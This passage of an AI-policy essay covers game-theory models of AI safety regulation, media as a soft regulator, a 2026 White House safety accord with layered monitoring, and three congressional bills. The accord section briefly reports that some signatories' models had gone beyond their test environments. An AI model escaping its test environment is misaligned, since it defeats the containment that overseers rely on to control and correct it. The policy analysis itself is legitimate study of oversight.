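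Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, users widely adopt unsafe AI, or users widely adopt safe AI. Safe AI is widely adopted when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and occasional checks are still practical for users. The model assumes the penalty is always applied, so a regulator should compare it with the average fine, not the maximum.

The model probably makes checking look more useful than it is for AI safety, because it assumes that a user who checks always learns whether the developer was safe.

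Journalists could do some of the checking for users. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market with no regulator, where users can pay for a careful news outlet or follow a free one that guesses at random. If every user follows an outlet that is right 90% of the time, it recommends safe developers 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, so being safe pays as long as it costs less than 80% of what a developer earns from adoption. If the outlet is right only 60% of the time, that limit falls to 20%. In the paper's simulations, safe development collapses when reports are too unreliable or when reporting or safety costs too much.

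*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds regulators who may not bother to enforce the rules and commentators who may not bother to investigate. Commentators can examine developers or regulators. The paper concludes that good governance depends on making high-quality commentary worth producing. This also matters for public scorecards and assessors' reports, because anyone can read them without helping to pay for them.

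In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had AI models play the user, developer and regulator. In single-round games, some users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. This encouraged trust and safe development with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but led to little trust with Mistral Large. Because the result depended on the model, it is weak evidence about how people would behave.

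### The White House accord

The most prominent American agreement on AI safety is not backed by any of the tools above. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that three of the six companies had already disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments.

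The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outsider checks it again. The Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the accord's wording on the fourth layer, an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from the other three and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

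In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan lists five commitments, which leave a good deal open:

| Date | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | How much power it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, when it must finish and whether it can publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
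| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | How demanding they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | What happens if a company does not |

The last one is weakly worded, since the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

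A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor later sees very little. Having an auditor will at most distinguish the six companies from Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In the formula, the fine is zero, so a company that breaks its word risks only its reputation and the government's displeasure. That displeasure may deter companies after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June. But officials can act on it for reasons other than safety, and they may hesitate to act against an ally. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, and that he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political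 committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that OpenAI would be treated leniently, but a regulator with published rules would give people less reason to suspect it.

The accord may still be useful as a draft for legislation. It states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and a legislator could do so by adding a deadline for the auditors' reports, a duty to publish their findings and a fine. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

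### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
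| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as release |
| Status | Not law | Not law | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would cover the most conduct that outsiders cannot see, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. One government team could also apply the same tests at every developer, which no private assessor has yet done. Buyers would learn from the tests only if the team published each company's results. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities.

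The other two bills rely on private verifiers, so they would have to solve the problems that Gujarat had with its pollution auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required verifiers to obtain a government licence, but licensing alone would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient verifier.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced an outline only on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy, and the other two have no formal Republican sponsor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. If the SAFE AI Act became law,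 most of its measures would start 18 months later, but the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the July bill was meant to create "a uniform national standard", but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Companies would find one national rule cheaper to follow, but overriding state laws before a federal regulator was working could leave a period with neither state nor federal oversight. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a broad override, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

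### Would these rules protect the leading companies?

Critics object that compulsory credentials would help the largest developers keep out competitors. The cost of an audit or a safety team does not shrink in proportion to a firm's size. If complying costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

Investors have been among the loudest critics. Olson quotes Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei's proposals for regulation were sincere but would also benefit Anthropic's business in the long term. "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence," Baker wrote. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

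Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting smaller firms. SB 53 reserves its main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the July FRONTIER Act also scaled its requirements with a developer's size. But a small company can build a dangerous model. A regulator could instead apply the rules to any sufficiently capable model and pay for the tests with a levy on revenue. A 0.1% levy would take $20 million from the larger developer above and $100,000 from the smaller one.

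Open-weight models are harder to regulate because once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer filter requests, watch for misuse or withdraw it. A law that required every developer to do these things would in effect ban open weights. Olson writes that this would anger many American businesses, which use open models because they are cheaper and easier to adapt, and that most of the best open models are Chinese. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft have also embraced open models.

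Open weights worry regulators, but they also make a model easier to examine. Anyone can test the model, repeat others' tests and study its internal workings without the developer's permission. A regulator could require tests with the safeguards removed, since criminals can remove them too, and allow the release of any model that is not dangerous without them. This would work even for a Chinese developer whose offices American inspectors cannot enter. The rule would permit most open models but might block the most capable ones. Supporters of open weights would then have to argue that the benefits of releasing those models justify the danger.

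Who writes a standard matters as well as how strict it is. The economist Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that a profession that sets its own entry standard may set it too high, because keeping people out raises its members' incomes. The White House accord raises the same concern, since its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards for the industry.

Leading companies may also use their influence to keep rules weak. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. If Hashim is right, the bill is a good reason for lawmakers not to let any developer write the rules, though it is little evidence that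 Anthropic wants strict rules to burden its rivals.

Leaving the market alone does not give newcomers an equal chance either. A hospital that cannot judge how careful developers are may well choose a famous name, and a careful start-up has no cheap way to show the hospital that it is careful. It would have one if the government paid for a demanding test and published the results.
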